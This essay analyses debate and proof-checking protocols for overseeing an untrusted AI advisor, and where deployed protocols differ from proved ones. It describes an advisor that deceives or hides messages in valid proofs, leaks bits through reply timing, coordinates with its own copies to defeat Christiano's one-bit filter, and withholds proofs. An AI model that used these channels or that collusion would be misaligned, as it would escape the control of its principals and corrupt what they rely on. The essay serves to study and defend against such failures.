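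Sum-check also has a machine-checked proof of completeness and soundness, written in Isabelle/HOL by Garvía Bosshard and colleagues. As far as they know, it was the first such proof for a protocol whose number of rounds grows with the input. They first proved the result for any mathematical objects that satisfy a short list of axioms, then showed that ordinary polynomials satisfy them. The second step also shows that the axioms are consistent. If they contradicted each other, the first result would apply to nothing.

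They wanted a machine-checked proof because published work on similar protocols had contained a series of errors. One analysis understated the probability of cheating. One system published extra setup information that made it insecure, and this flaw affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses this proof to analyse Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for checking whole computations. The Isabelle files contain no unfinished proofs and no added axioms. Each result has a label showing whether Isabelle checked it fully, partly or not at all, a practice other authors should copy. A separate set of machine-checked contracts connects only parts of the accompanying Rust program to the mathematical model.

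### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument in steps that people can judge. This may be far longer than the argument the AI used. Suppose Alice needs 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps a person could judge. The full transcript then has a million steps. If Alice instead wrote the short version, let Bob pick one step, and expanded only that step, she would write a total of 2,000.

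This shortcut lets a dishonest Alice win. Take a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. He has to guess, and then Alice divides the chosen interval again. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

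*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a defense for Bob. He makes up a similar number whose factors he knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice about it. If the copy also claims that there are no factors, Bob can prove it wrong. This works for factoring but not in general, because for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making up an example with a known solution is as hard as solving the problem.

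*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different solution, in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which one to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She gains if she correctly identifies the direction of an error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

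In the factoring example with ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one interval contains a factor, with each equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true and gives all ten together no chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that N is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever interval she picks, she will probably find that Bob's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points, or by only 1 after another division. She gains little because she can't point to a serious mistake.

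For an argument with d levels, the theorem gives these bounds on Alice's payoff:

```
Completeness   an honest Alice with a suitable argument
               earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1)
Soundness      for every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average to
               P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η
```

Bob can make η smaller by computing more. ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because one wrong step invalidates it.

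If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. This is the safer kind of failure, since the protocol rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for precise mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This division makes sense because each method suits claims that the other handles badly.

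The protocol may require a lot of computation from Bob. The bound on the size of his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. For q = 10, this factor is about a billion. Keeping q small limits the benefit, because the protocol saves much only when ρ is far below q. But the bound comes from one particular construction, and a trained Bob might need much less computation.

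A more basic limitation is that the soundness bound applies to an average over many questions. If training succeeds, Alice answers almost all questions correctly, and her average payoff shows whether it has. But an adversarial advisor could answer a million questions honestly and lie about one important one, and its average payoff would barely change. Sum-check avoids this problem because its bound applies to each false claim.

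The history of this theorem is another reason to check proofs by machine. An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it by using the overall probability of each claim. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Lean for rejecting the second author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

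### Systematic human error

All these debate protocols eventually rely on a human answer. The verifier can manage random disagreement between people by asking more of them, but this doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. It adds a rule that Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would still hold if the errors fell in the worst possible places. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists.

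It is unclear which questions "all questions" includes. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but if the debaters steer every argument towards the strange questions that make up the other 1%, the human answers could all be wrong. Measuring ε on the questions that come up in trained debates would avoid this, and researchers can observe those questions. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

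Wei Dai commented that ε often can't be measured, because nobody has correct answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that for some questions a team of experts with more time can supply better answers. For the rest, he would raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this second method "isn't amazing". That seems right, because it sets ε by how much caution users will tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

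Wei Dai also asked which questions have arguments that survive such errors, and worried that Bob could replace every relevant answer while staying within his limit. This objection is serious for narrow questions, where only a few human answers may bear on the claim. Those are a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions, so Bob can replace them all.

### Doing without an honest opponent

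Debate also assumes that Bob is able and willing to expose Alice. Chen and colleagues regard this as unrealistic because it requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The provers don't have to be equally matched in every respect, since the 2023 theorem holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. But the theorem doesn't help if Bob is dishonest too. If Alice and Bob are copies of one untrusted advisor and both want the principal to accept a false answer, they can succeed if Bob doesn't challenge Alice.

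Chen and colleagues therefore returned to a single prover and looked for computations that escape the impossibility result. One group consists of robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover lists all the questions the computation asks and all the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without being able to break the cryptography.
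2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation returns "yes" with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the list, and the prover reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, 500 random checks miss them all with probability less than 0.7%. If fewer than 1% are wrong, they do not affect the result, provided the computation is robust to that level of error. The number of checks depends only on ε, not on the length of the list.

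This protocol is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography, which is a significant assumption to make about an advisor more capable than the principal. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more rounds and more communication.

They also study oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one oracle query, because a false list of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere, as in sum-check. Standard methods can put a database in this form, but human judgement doesn't come that way, so robustness is the relevant condition for human judges.

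Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural for human judgement, because a result that changes with a few unreliable answers doesn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority of several people's answers. This works for conclusions that depend on a broad body of evidence, but not for their own introductory example, a long contract in which every passage must be correct. One bad passage in 10,000 makes the contract bad, so a prover has to lie about only one answer. Even if five people are asked about each passage, the prover can hide the bad one with three false answers out of 50,000. A verifier that checks answers at random would still need to check a large share of them.

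Checking the contract is far more efficient with an honest opponent who points to the bad passage. The choice of protocol therefore depends on which risk worries the principal most. Debate can handle claims that a single flaw would invalidate, but it fails if the two provers cooperate. The single-prover protocols don't need an opponent, but they work only when no small set of answers determines the result.

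### How much a judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. These bits can come from the problem's input or the debate transcript.

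Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates can solve the problem. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. The verifier reads this 20-bit number and three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. In general, for a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the verifier a short piece of advice that depends only on the input's length. It contains every problem that debate can decide efficiently, so none of them requires the judge to read more than a logarithmic number of bits.

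The judge can't do much better. If every bit of an n-bit input can affect the answer, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits, and choosing them at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. This is slightly too optimistic, since 20 is the lower limit. If checking the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, the bound is 43 queries, which is still very few for an input of that size.

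This result is consistent with the 20 million judgements in the 2023 protocol because the two theorems concern different quantities. In the 2026 model, every bit has a definite value that the verifier can read without error, and most of the bits it reads only specify where to look. In the 2023 model, human answers vary, so the verifier needs a large sample to estimate one probability precisely. The 2026 theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is an open question whether reading so few bits is enough when debaters have limited computing power or when the protocol relies on human judgement.

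### Trained models in the roles

The theorems describe what ideal players can achieve. Hammond and Adam-Day trained neural networks to play the prover and the verifier, and let the verifier learn its own questions.

Their first task was to decide whether two small graphs, networks of about ten points, have the same structure. They limited the verifier so that it couldn't solve the task alone. With one prover and several rounds of questions, the verifier learned to answer almost perfectly. A good strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't use this strategy in a protocol that doesn't let it ask questions, and that protocol didn't improve its performance. Debate didn't either, probably because the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

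The second task was to find subtle bugs in Python programs. GPT-4o was used for the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the verifier. Every protocol improved on a verifier trained alone. Two of them raised accuracy by around 11%. In one, the verifier questioned a single prover, and in the other it questioned two provers that could not communicate with each other.

Part of this gain probably came from a weak baseline. The training method used only examples the verifier had guessed correctly, so a verifier that already accepted few programs came to accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the correct answers, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

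The results for the hardest cases are more relevant when the advisor is untrusted. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and the improved training method reduced the number further for every protocol. But some remained, and an adversarial advisor would look for them.

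Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method does not guarantee safety in its current form, and that it trains a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time. The principal could end up with a better verifier, but also with an advisor that has practised deceiving that verifier.

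## When a deployed protocol differs from the proved one

A theorem about an interaction protocol describes ideal parties that draw perfectly random numbers, never lose their place in the exchange, and take part in nothing except the protocol. Real software often falls short. Most of the documented cases come from cryptography, because cryptographers have decades of experience with protocols that had a security proof and still broke.

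### The parts of a security proof

A machine-checked security proof has four parts: a model of what each party does, a list of the attacker's powers, the property to prove, and the assumptions, which are usually about the cryptography. Proof Ladders, an online tutorial, works through an example in which a client and a server agree on a secret key over a network the attacker controls. The property to prove is that whenever a client accepts a key, a server has already accepted the same key with the same parameters.

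A mistake in the model can make this property trivially true. For example, if a typo swaps two values on the server's side, no client ever accepts a key. The tutorial therefore recommends checking that at least one run of the protocol finishes. Another version of the model contains only honest servers, so a proof about it does not cover a client that contacts a dishonest one.

Proof tools do not catch such mistakes, and people sometimes miss them too. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examines a protocol whose developers had proved it sound in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and had compiled the result into supposedly high-assurance code. The soundness proof, which Pereira had worked on, was wrong, and honest verifiers could accept false statements.

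Claude, an AI system, wrote most of the Lean proofs for VEIL, a protocol from the company Succinct. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn in *VEIL* that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the published protocol or any implementation, and that people have to check this. They arranged their document to make the comparison easy. A principal should demand the same from an advisor that proves its own protocol secure.

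### Two kinds of model

In the symbolic model, messages are formulas, and the attacker can do only what a list of equations allows. Encryption usually has one equation:

```
Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m
```

Anyone with the encrypted message and the key k can recover m, but an attacker without k learns nothing about m. ProVerif and Tamarin, two widely used symbolic tools, work out which messages an attacker could ever obtain. They can do this for any number of sessions, which matters because some protocols are secure only up to a certain number. *SoK* (Barbosa, Barthe et al.) reports that Tamarin needed about five hours to analyse the protocol that authenticates 5G phones, and about a week and 100 GB of memory for TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic.

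This automation depends on treating the cryptography as perfect. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) notes that a symbolic attacker cannot exploit weaknesses in an algorithm or measure timing. It also cannot use half a key. If the modeller leaves out a true equation, the attacker becomes weaker without warning. For example, some real signatures reveal the signed message, but signatures in Proof Ladders' basic model do not. The symbolic model also has no probabilities, so it can't express a bound such as the 2% chance of cheating in the sum-check example.

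In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that can make random choices. A protocol is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running within time t breaks it with probability above ε. The usual proof changes the protocol in small steps, bounds how much each step changes the attacker's probability of success, and ends with a version simple enough to calculate that probability directly. EasyCrypt checks proofs of this kind.

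Computational proofs usually take more human work than symbolic ones, so people often reduce a protocol to its cryptographic core to keep the proof manageable. Barbosa and colleagues warn that attackers often get in through the omitted parts. In either model, the parties handle lost messages and restarts only if someone has described how.

### Challenges that the prover can predict

Sum-check is sound only if the prover can't predict the verifier's challenges. In the earlier example, the true sum was 4, the prover claimed 5, and all arithmetic was modulo 101. If the prover knows that the first challenge will be 5, it can send the line 23 + 60X. The line's values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 83, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the first check passes. At X = 5, the line equals 323, or 20 modulo 101, which is the correct value. From there the prover answers honestly, and the verifier accepts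 the false sum every time.

Many deployed protocols let the prover compute the challenges. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover feeds the exchange so far into a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking number, and uses that number as the next challenge. The verifier no longer has to send anything, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

In the deployed protocol, a dishonest prover can privately try different messages until it gets a convenient challenge. With a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1, a trillion attempts raise its chance of success from less than one in 10¹⁸ to up to about one in a million. A larger modulus solves this problem.

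The hash must also cover everything the prover could otherwise change afterwards. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that proves which reward model (a model that scores an AI system's answers) produced a score. Before each challenge, its prototype hashes the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages. If the hash left something out, a dishonest prover could choose that part after seeing the challenge.

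The security argument for VRMaaS treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function with completely random outputs, which no real hash function is. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this difference matters for practical systems based on the GKR protocol, which checks whole computations. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, they showed that for every hash function there is a computation for which the transformed protocol accepts a false statement. They also showed how to rewrite any computation to make a false proof about it possible without changing its results.

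The interactive GKR theorem is still true. The attack works because a real hash function is a program, so the computation being checked can contain a copy of it, which is impossible with a random oracle. The GKR paper with the machine-checked core leaves Fiat–Shamir out of its analysis and does not establish that the running program's challenges are uniform and independent.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the vulnerable computations are highly contrived. That is less reassuring when a principal's advisor, rather than a trusted developer, supplies the computation along with the proof, since the advisor could contrive a vulnerable one.

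A principal who questions an advisor live can avoid the transform by drawing each challenge only after the advisor's message arrives. But if the principal's random number generator is seeded from the clock, an advisor that knows roughly when the session began may be able to predict the challenges. This risk is inferred from the theory, not from a reported attack on an AI protocol.

### The Wi-Fi key that was installed twice

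WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, starts each connection with the 4-way handshake, four messages that the device and the access point use to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh key. Researchers published a proof of the handshake's security in 2005, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to break WPA2.

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef explains that the device installs the new key when it receives the third message. The device then numbers the packets it sends and encrypts each one with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet number. If the access point receives no reply to the third message, it sends the message again, and the device reinstalls the key and restarts its numbering. An attacker can cause this by blocking the replies. Two different packets then get the same number and the same stream of bits, so anyone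 who can guess the contents of one can work out the other.

The 2005 proof correctly showed that the key stays secret and that the two parties are who they claim to be, and both remain true during the attack. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out installing the same key twice.

The standard required devices to accept repeated copies of the third message, which made the attack possible. Windows and iOS ignored these copies, which violated the standard but protected them from this version of the attack. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the key that all devices on a network share.

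A verifier that questions an advisor can fail in a similar way. Suppose it crashes after sending a challenge and restarts from a saved copy of its state, including the state of its random number generator. It will then send the same challenge again, and the advisor can change its earlier message to fit that challenge. The soundness theorem doesn't cover this because the verifier in the theorem never restarts.

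Fresh challenges are not enough if the advisor can abandon any session whose challenge would expose a false claim. In the sum-check example, a cheating prover with a 2% chance of success per session would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 sessions. The principal should count an abandoned session as a failure, or make the soundness error so small that repeated attempts are still unlikely to succeed. Both examples are inferences from the WPA2 case and the soundness bound.

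### Secure separately, insecure together

WPA2's handshake and its encryption each had a security proof. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) point out in *Release the Kraken* that the flaw came from the interaction between the two. The encryption is secure if no packet number repeats under the same key. The handshake was supposed to supply fresh keys, but its proof did not guarantee that a device would install each key only once.

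Two secure protocols can also fail when used together, even if neither contains a mistake. Suppose someone splits a secret number into a random number r and the difference between the secret and r, working modulo some large number. One protocol publishes r and another publishes the difference. Each number is random and reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who sees both can add them to recover the secret.

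Barbosa and colleagues note that most game-based security definitions, including the usual ones in EasyCrypt proofs, don't guarantee that secure parts stay secure when combined. Universal composability is a stricter definition that does. Its proofs show that no surrounding system can distinguish the protocol from an ideal version run by a trusted third party. Such proofs are harder, and machine-checked ones were still rare when Barbosa and colleagues wrote.

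A principal might combine a proof checker with a debate. The checker confirms that a program meets a specification, and the debate decides whether the specification describes what the principal needs. If the advisor shows the debaters one version of the specification and the checker another, the principal can get the wrong program even when both procedures work correctly.

A partial remedy, proposed in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), is for anyone relying on an AI system's answer to first record a cryptographic commitment to the question, specification, answer, proof, checker version and time. If the debate uses the same record, nobody can swap the specification unnoticed. The proposal explicitly does not address whether the inputs are authentic or whether the specification is correct.

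### Defects in verified cryptographic libraries

Software that runs a protocol depends on a cryptographic library, and even a formally verified library contains code that no proof covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app's newest encryption.

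A week after the first version of the paper appeared, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, and that bugs usually appear in the unverified wrappers and platform-specific parts around it. HACL*, an older library he worked on, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified C connecting code. Over nine years, most of its reported bugs were in the connecting code, though the library's developers also had to correct the specifications twice.

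Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, answered the same day with a post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), "CE Labs" being another name for Cryspen. The revised paper places four of the thirteen vulnerabilities in verified specifications and proofs: a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation, a false proof about converting data into bytes, and a wrong specification of multiplication that undermined proofs relying on it as an axiom.

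The two sides may disagree partly because they use "verified code" differently. Code that matches a wrong specification has no bug under the narrower definition but a serious one under Kobeissi's broader definition. The broader definition is the useful one for a principal who relies on the library, because a wrong specification can make the program just as unsafe as a coding error can.

Bhargavan also said he would like to know whether the company's translation tools had introduced a bug. One of them, hax, translates Rust code into the language the proofs are written in. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of difference between the original code and the translation, so a proof about the translation may not hold for the program that runs.

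*Verification Theatre* also compares Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code. It finds the same types of failure in both, but the developers differ in how systematically they document what they have proved and rerun the proofs. A principal should ask what the developers of the verifier's software have proved and whether they systematically rerun the proofs, especially for the parts that read the advisor's messages. Those parts handle hostile input, and in many projects they are unverified.

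### The proof of ZKsync's verifier

ZKsync processes large numbers of transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and sends Ethereum a short proof that it followed the rules. A program on the blockchain, called the verifier, checks this proof, and a mistake in the program could let someone steal money. Nethermind's *Who verifies the (zk) verifier?* (2025) describes how the company verified this program in EasyCrypt in about two and a half months.

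The program has 1,710 lines of Yul, a low-level language for Ethereum. Nethermind proved that the program carries out the verification algorithm exactly as specified, a property it calls honesty. The proof used several versions of each function, and Nethermind proved that each version behaves like the one before. The first used 256-bit machine words and explicit memory. The next used ordinary integers, which required proving that no calculation overflows. The last used the mathematical objects from the papers that introduced the algorithm.

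Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) does not prove soundness, the property that a malicious prover cannot forge a proof. Nethermind believes this property holds under the usual cryptographic assumptions, but lists it among the critical properties it left out of the EasyCrypt proof for lack of time. A program can follow its specification even if the specification describes an unsound algorithm.

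The honesty proof also has its own assumptions:

- Nethermind's model covers only the Yul operations that this program uses, and the team checked it mainly by reading it alongside the official description.
- A modified compiler produced the version that EasyCrypt analysed, so the result depends on that version matching the deployed program.
- Four built-in Ethereum functions, three of them for elliptic curves, behave as modelled.
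- The program never runs out of gas, the fee that pays for computation on Ethereum. If it does, it should simply stop, so this assumption doesn't weaken the result much.

Checking by reading can miss details. One of Ethereum's operations multiplies two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a third. If the third number is 0, the official rules define the result as 0. Nethermind calls the match between this operation and its own definition immediate, but its definition has no separate case for 0. This probably doesn't matter here, because the published example always divides by the same large prime. A program that let an untrusted party choose the divisor would need closer checking.

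Nethermind also assumed that the circuits, the equations that define a valid transaction, are correct. If an equation is missing, a prover can give a valid proof of an invalid transaction. Veridise's *ZKsync Airbender Security* reports that a project to verify the circuits of Airbender, a different ZKsync system, led to fixes for three critical soundness flaws. Veridise sold the verification work and has an interest in its success, but it quotes an engineer at ZKsync's developer who says that testing alone can't give confidence about such flaws.

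The equivalent result for a principal would be a proof that the questioning software follows the published debate protocol. Such a proof would rule out many programming mistakes, but the principal would still need the theorem about the protocol and a reason to believe the theorem's assumptions hold.

### A judge model in place of people

The debate theorems rely on an oracle for human judgement. Asking people is slow, so a principal may use another AI model as the judge. The theorems still apply, but they then guarantee the answer supported by the model's judgements, not by people's.

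The 2023 theorem can be used to estimate the damage roughly, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not do so. Suppose that on every question, the judge model's probability of saying yes is within 5 percentage points of people's. If K, the theorem's measure of the computation's sensitivity, is 1, the result shifts by less than 5 points. An honest Alice then keeps her guarantee when people's judgements support her answer with probability above 72%, instead of 67%. If K is 7, the result can shift by as much as 35 points. This is more than the distance between the theorem's thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, so an answer that people's judgements count against could win.

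The 5-point limit has to hold for every question the debaters might raise, because a dishonest debater can steer towards any exceptions, just as it can exploit systematic human errors. A test that finds close agreement on average doesn't show that the limit holds for every question.

VRMaaS uses a cryptographic proof to tie each score to a specific set of model weights, so the service can't secretly substitute a different judge model. The proof doesn't establish that the scores agree with human judgement. The principal can check that only by comparing the model with people, preferably on questions chosen by someone trying to make them disagree.

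### What attackers found that the proofs missed

Vanhoef and Piessens also examined how real devices implement the Wi-Fi standard. Some access points accepted an old copy of the handshake's fourth message, which made a key reinstallation easy to trigger. Some devices reused numbers that should have been random, and others accepted any replayed broadcast. A proof about the standard could not have revealed these faults, because they were specific to certain products.

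They then attacked the standard's official fix, which was supposed to stop devices from reinstalling an old key. They got around it by combining ordinary key messages with messages from a power-saving feature, an interaction nobody had examined.

A search like this can't show that no other attacks exist. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* went further in 2020 with a proof based on a much more detailed Tamarin model, the first that could detect key reinstallation. The model includes the handshakes, the encryption, the power-saving feature and their interactions, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The researchers found the attacks in the model when it had no countermeasures, and proved that the keys stay secret with certain countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed.

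A principal can use the same sequence before relying on a questioning protocol. Testers play the advisor and control the connection. They delay, repeat and reorder messages, interrupt the verifier mid-session, and look for a repeated challenge or an answer accepted in the wrong session. Whatever they find is added to the model, and the proof must be redone against an attacker with those powers.

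## Side channels and answers reduced to a verdict

A valid proof can carry a message, because its author chooses among many valid proofs of the same statement. The author can rename variables, reorder lemmas or add steps that do nothing, and a sound checker accepts every version. A choice among N versions can carry log₂ N bits. In a proof of 17 million lines, one free yes-or-no choice per line gives 17 million bits, enough for about two million characters of text. An advisor could use this capacity to manipulate whoever reads the proof or to leave instructions for another AI system. A soundness theorem does not rule this out, because the proof that carries the message is still correct.

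### One bit at a fixed time

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed that the principal never see the advisor's proof. A filter between the hostile advisor and the principal runs a proof checker and reports only whether the message was a valid proof. It accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the advisor can't signal anything by answering early or late.

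The principal then releases the advisor if it supplied a proof and destroys it if it didn't. Christiano assumes the advisor wants its own release more than anything. The advisor can't falsely answer yes, because the filter checks the proof. It can only lie by withholding a proof it has found, and then the principal destroys the advisor.

One bit per question is enough to recover a whole proof, with a new advisor for every question. Suppose that proofs are strings of zeros and ones, and that the only valid ones of up to four digits are 0110, 1001 and 1011:

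```
Can you find a proof of length 1? 2? 3?    no, no, no
Of length 4?                               yes
Of length 4, starting with 0?              yes
Starting with 00?                          no, so it starts with 01
Starting with 010?                         no, so it starts with 011
Starting with 0110?                        yes
```

The principal has recovered 0110, the first in numerical order among the shortest proofs. If every advisor did its best, none of them influenced which valid proof the principal recovered. The eight questions match Christiano's count of two per bit.

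At that rate, a proof of a trillion bits takes two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano also describes a version that needs only about 80 questions. The principal first finds the right length in 40 questions by halving the range of possible lengths each time. The principal then adds random conditions, each met by about half of all possible strings, so k conditions reduce N valid proofs to about N/2ᵏ. The principal uses another 40 questions to find how many conditions leave only one or two proofs. Finally, the filter lets an entire proof through, which is supposed to be safe because the advisor has practically nothing else to send. After about 13 hours, the principal gets a random valid proof instead of the first in order.

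### Why the scheme fails

Christiano later added a note to the essay: "This scheme doesn't work at all." The advisors can cooperate without communicating if each can work out what the others will do. Suppose the proof 1011 contains a harmful message. The advisor that has to find a proof starting with 0 withholds 0110, and the one that has to find one starting with 100 withholds 1001. The principal then recovers 1011 and sees no sign that anything went wrong.

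Christiano had argued that no advisor would withhold a proof, because it would face destruction and gain nothing. Commenters replied that if the advisors' plan leads to a takeover of the world, they may be able to undo the punishment. The advisors might also commit to a joint plan before they know which of them will have to make the sacrifice, much as people might agree to draw lots. Christiano conceded that the scheme needs a theorem about what a rational agent will do, and that nobody could prove one.

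Each answer carries at most one bit, but a series of n answers can carry up to n bits. The slow version asks two questions for every bit of the proof, so cooperating advisors can convey as much information through their answers as through an ordinary proof. The fast version can fail after a single lie. Suppose there are 2^(600 billion) valid proofs of a trillion bits, and the first question about conditions is whether any proof meets 500 billion of them. If the advisor has such a proof but withholds it, the search settles on just under 500 billion conditions, which about 2^(100 billion) proofs meet. The last advisor can then convey about 100 billion bits by choosing among those proofs.

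*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists proposed ways to control an AI that only answers questions, including limiting it to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after each question so that it can't manipulate the user over a long series of questions. The objection to Christiano's scheme also applies to resetting, since a reset removes the AI's memory but not its ability to predict what its other copies will do.

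Some protocols give the advisor almost no choice about what to send. In sum-check, the claim and the verifier's challenges determine every message of an honest prover, and the verifier will almost certainly reject a prover that alters a message to hide something in it. The prover can still choose in which round to give up, which can leak about five bits in a 30-round protocol.

A filter must also be secure against the messages it checks. The kernel bugs of 2026 make it hard to believe one commenter's claim, on Christiano's essay, that proof checkers free of exploitable bugs already existed. A soundness bug can only change the filter's answer from no to yes, but a memory fault might let the message take over the filter, and then the one-bit limit no longer holds.

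### Whether one bit is useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, took the idea further in a dialogue about a "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle", named after standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI submits a proof, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody can read anything else from it. Bob, the sceptic, agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob replies that the oracle could advance some fields of mathematics by decades but AI safety research by perhaps a month, because the hard part of that research is knowing which theorems to prove. If the AI could suggest theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing people.

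AI has now settled Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis, but without the oracle's restrictions, so mathematicians received the whole proof and can study its methods. Under the oracle's rules they would have received only the word "yes", about a statement that many of them already assumed in their work. That would be worth much less, according to the discussion of Christiano's essay, because proofs of such problems usually bring new ideas that help elsewhere, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did for a broader conjecture. So far, Bob seems right that the verdict is the least valuable part of a mathematical breakthrough.

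Bob's argument is weaker for a principal who already has a precise question. If the principal's own staff have written a proof checker and its specification, the theorem that the code meets the specification is fixed in advance, and they need only a yes. A no is less useful because the theorem may be false, or the advisor may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. If the advisor wrote the checker, the code is already a long message from the advisor, so hiding the proof achieves little.

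### How much the timing can carry

Without a fixed reply time, a yes or no carries more than one bit. The number of bits is at most the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the receiver can tell apart:

```
yes or no, always after 10 minutes         log₂ 2          = 1 bit
yes or no, at any of 600 seconds           log₂ 1200       ≈ 10.2 bits
yes or no, at any of 600,000 milliseconds  log₂ 1,200,000  ≈ 20.2 bits
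```

If the advisor can choose which of 600 seconds to reply in, its answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions could carry about 1,020 bits, or some 128 characters, instead of 100 bits. Each thousandfold increase in the clock's precision adds only about ten bits per answer.

A fixed reply time restores the limit of one bit only if nothing else varies. An error message that looks different from a "no" creates a third outcome and raises the limit to 1.6 bits. The filter should also stop any unfinished check before the deadline and report a "no". Otherwise, a proof that arrives in the last second and takes five minutes to check would delay the reply by an amount that the advisor controls.

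The reply also has to arrive at a fixed time, to within the precision of the receiver's clock. Suppose the checker's workload can delay the reply by up to a millisecond, and the receiver can distinguish 100 moments within that millisecond. With two possible verdicts, the answer can then carry up to log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6.

### Proving that a program does not leak

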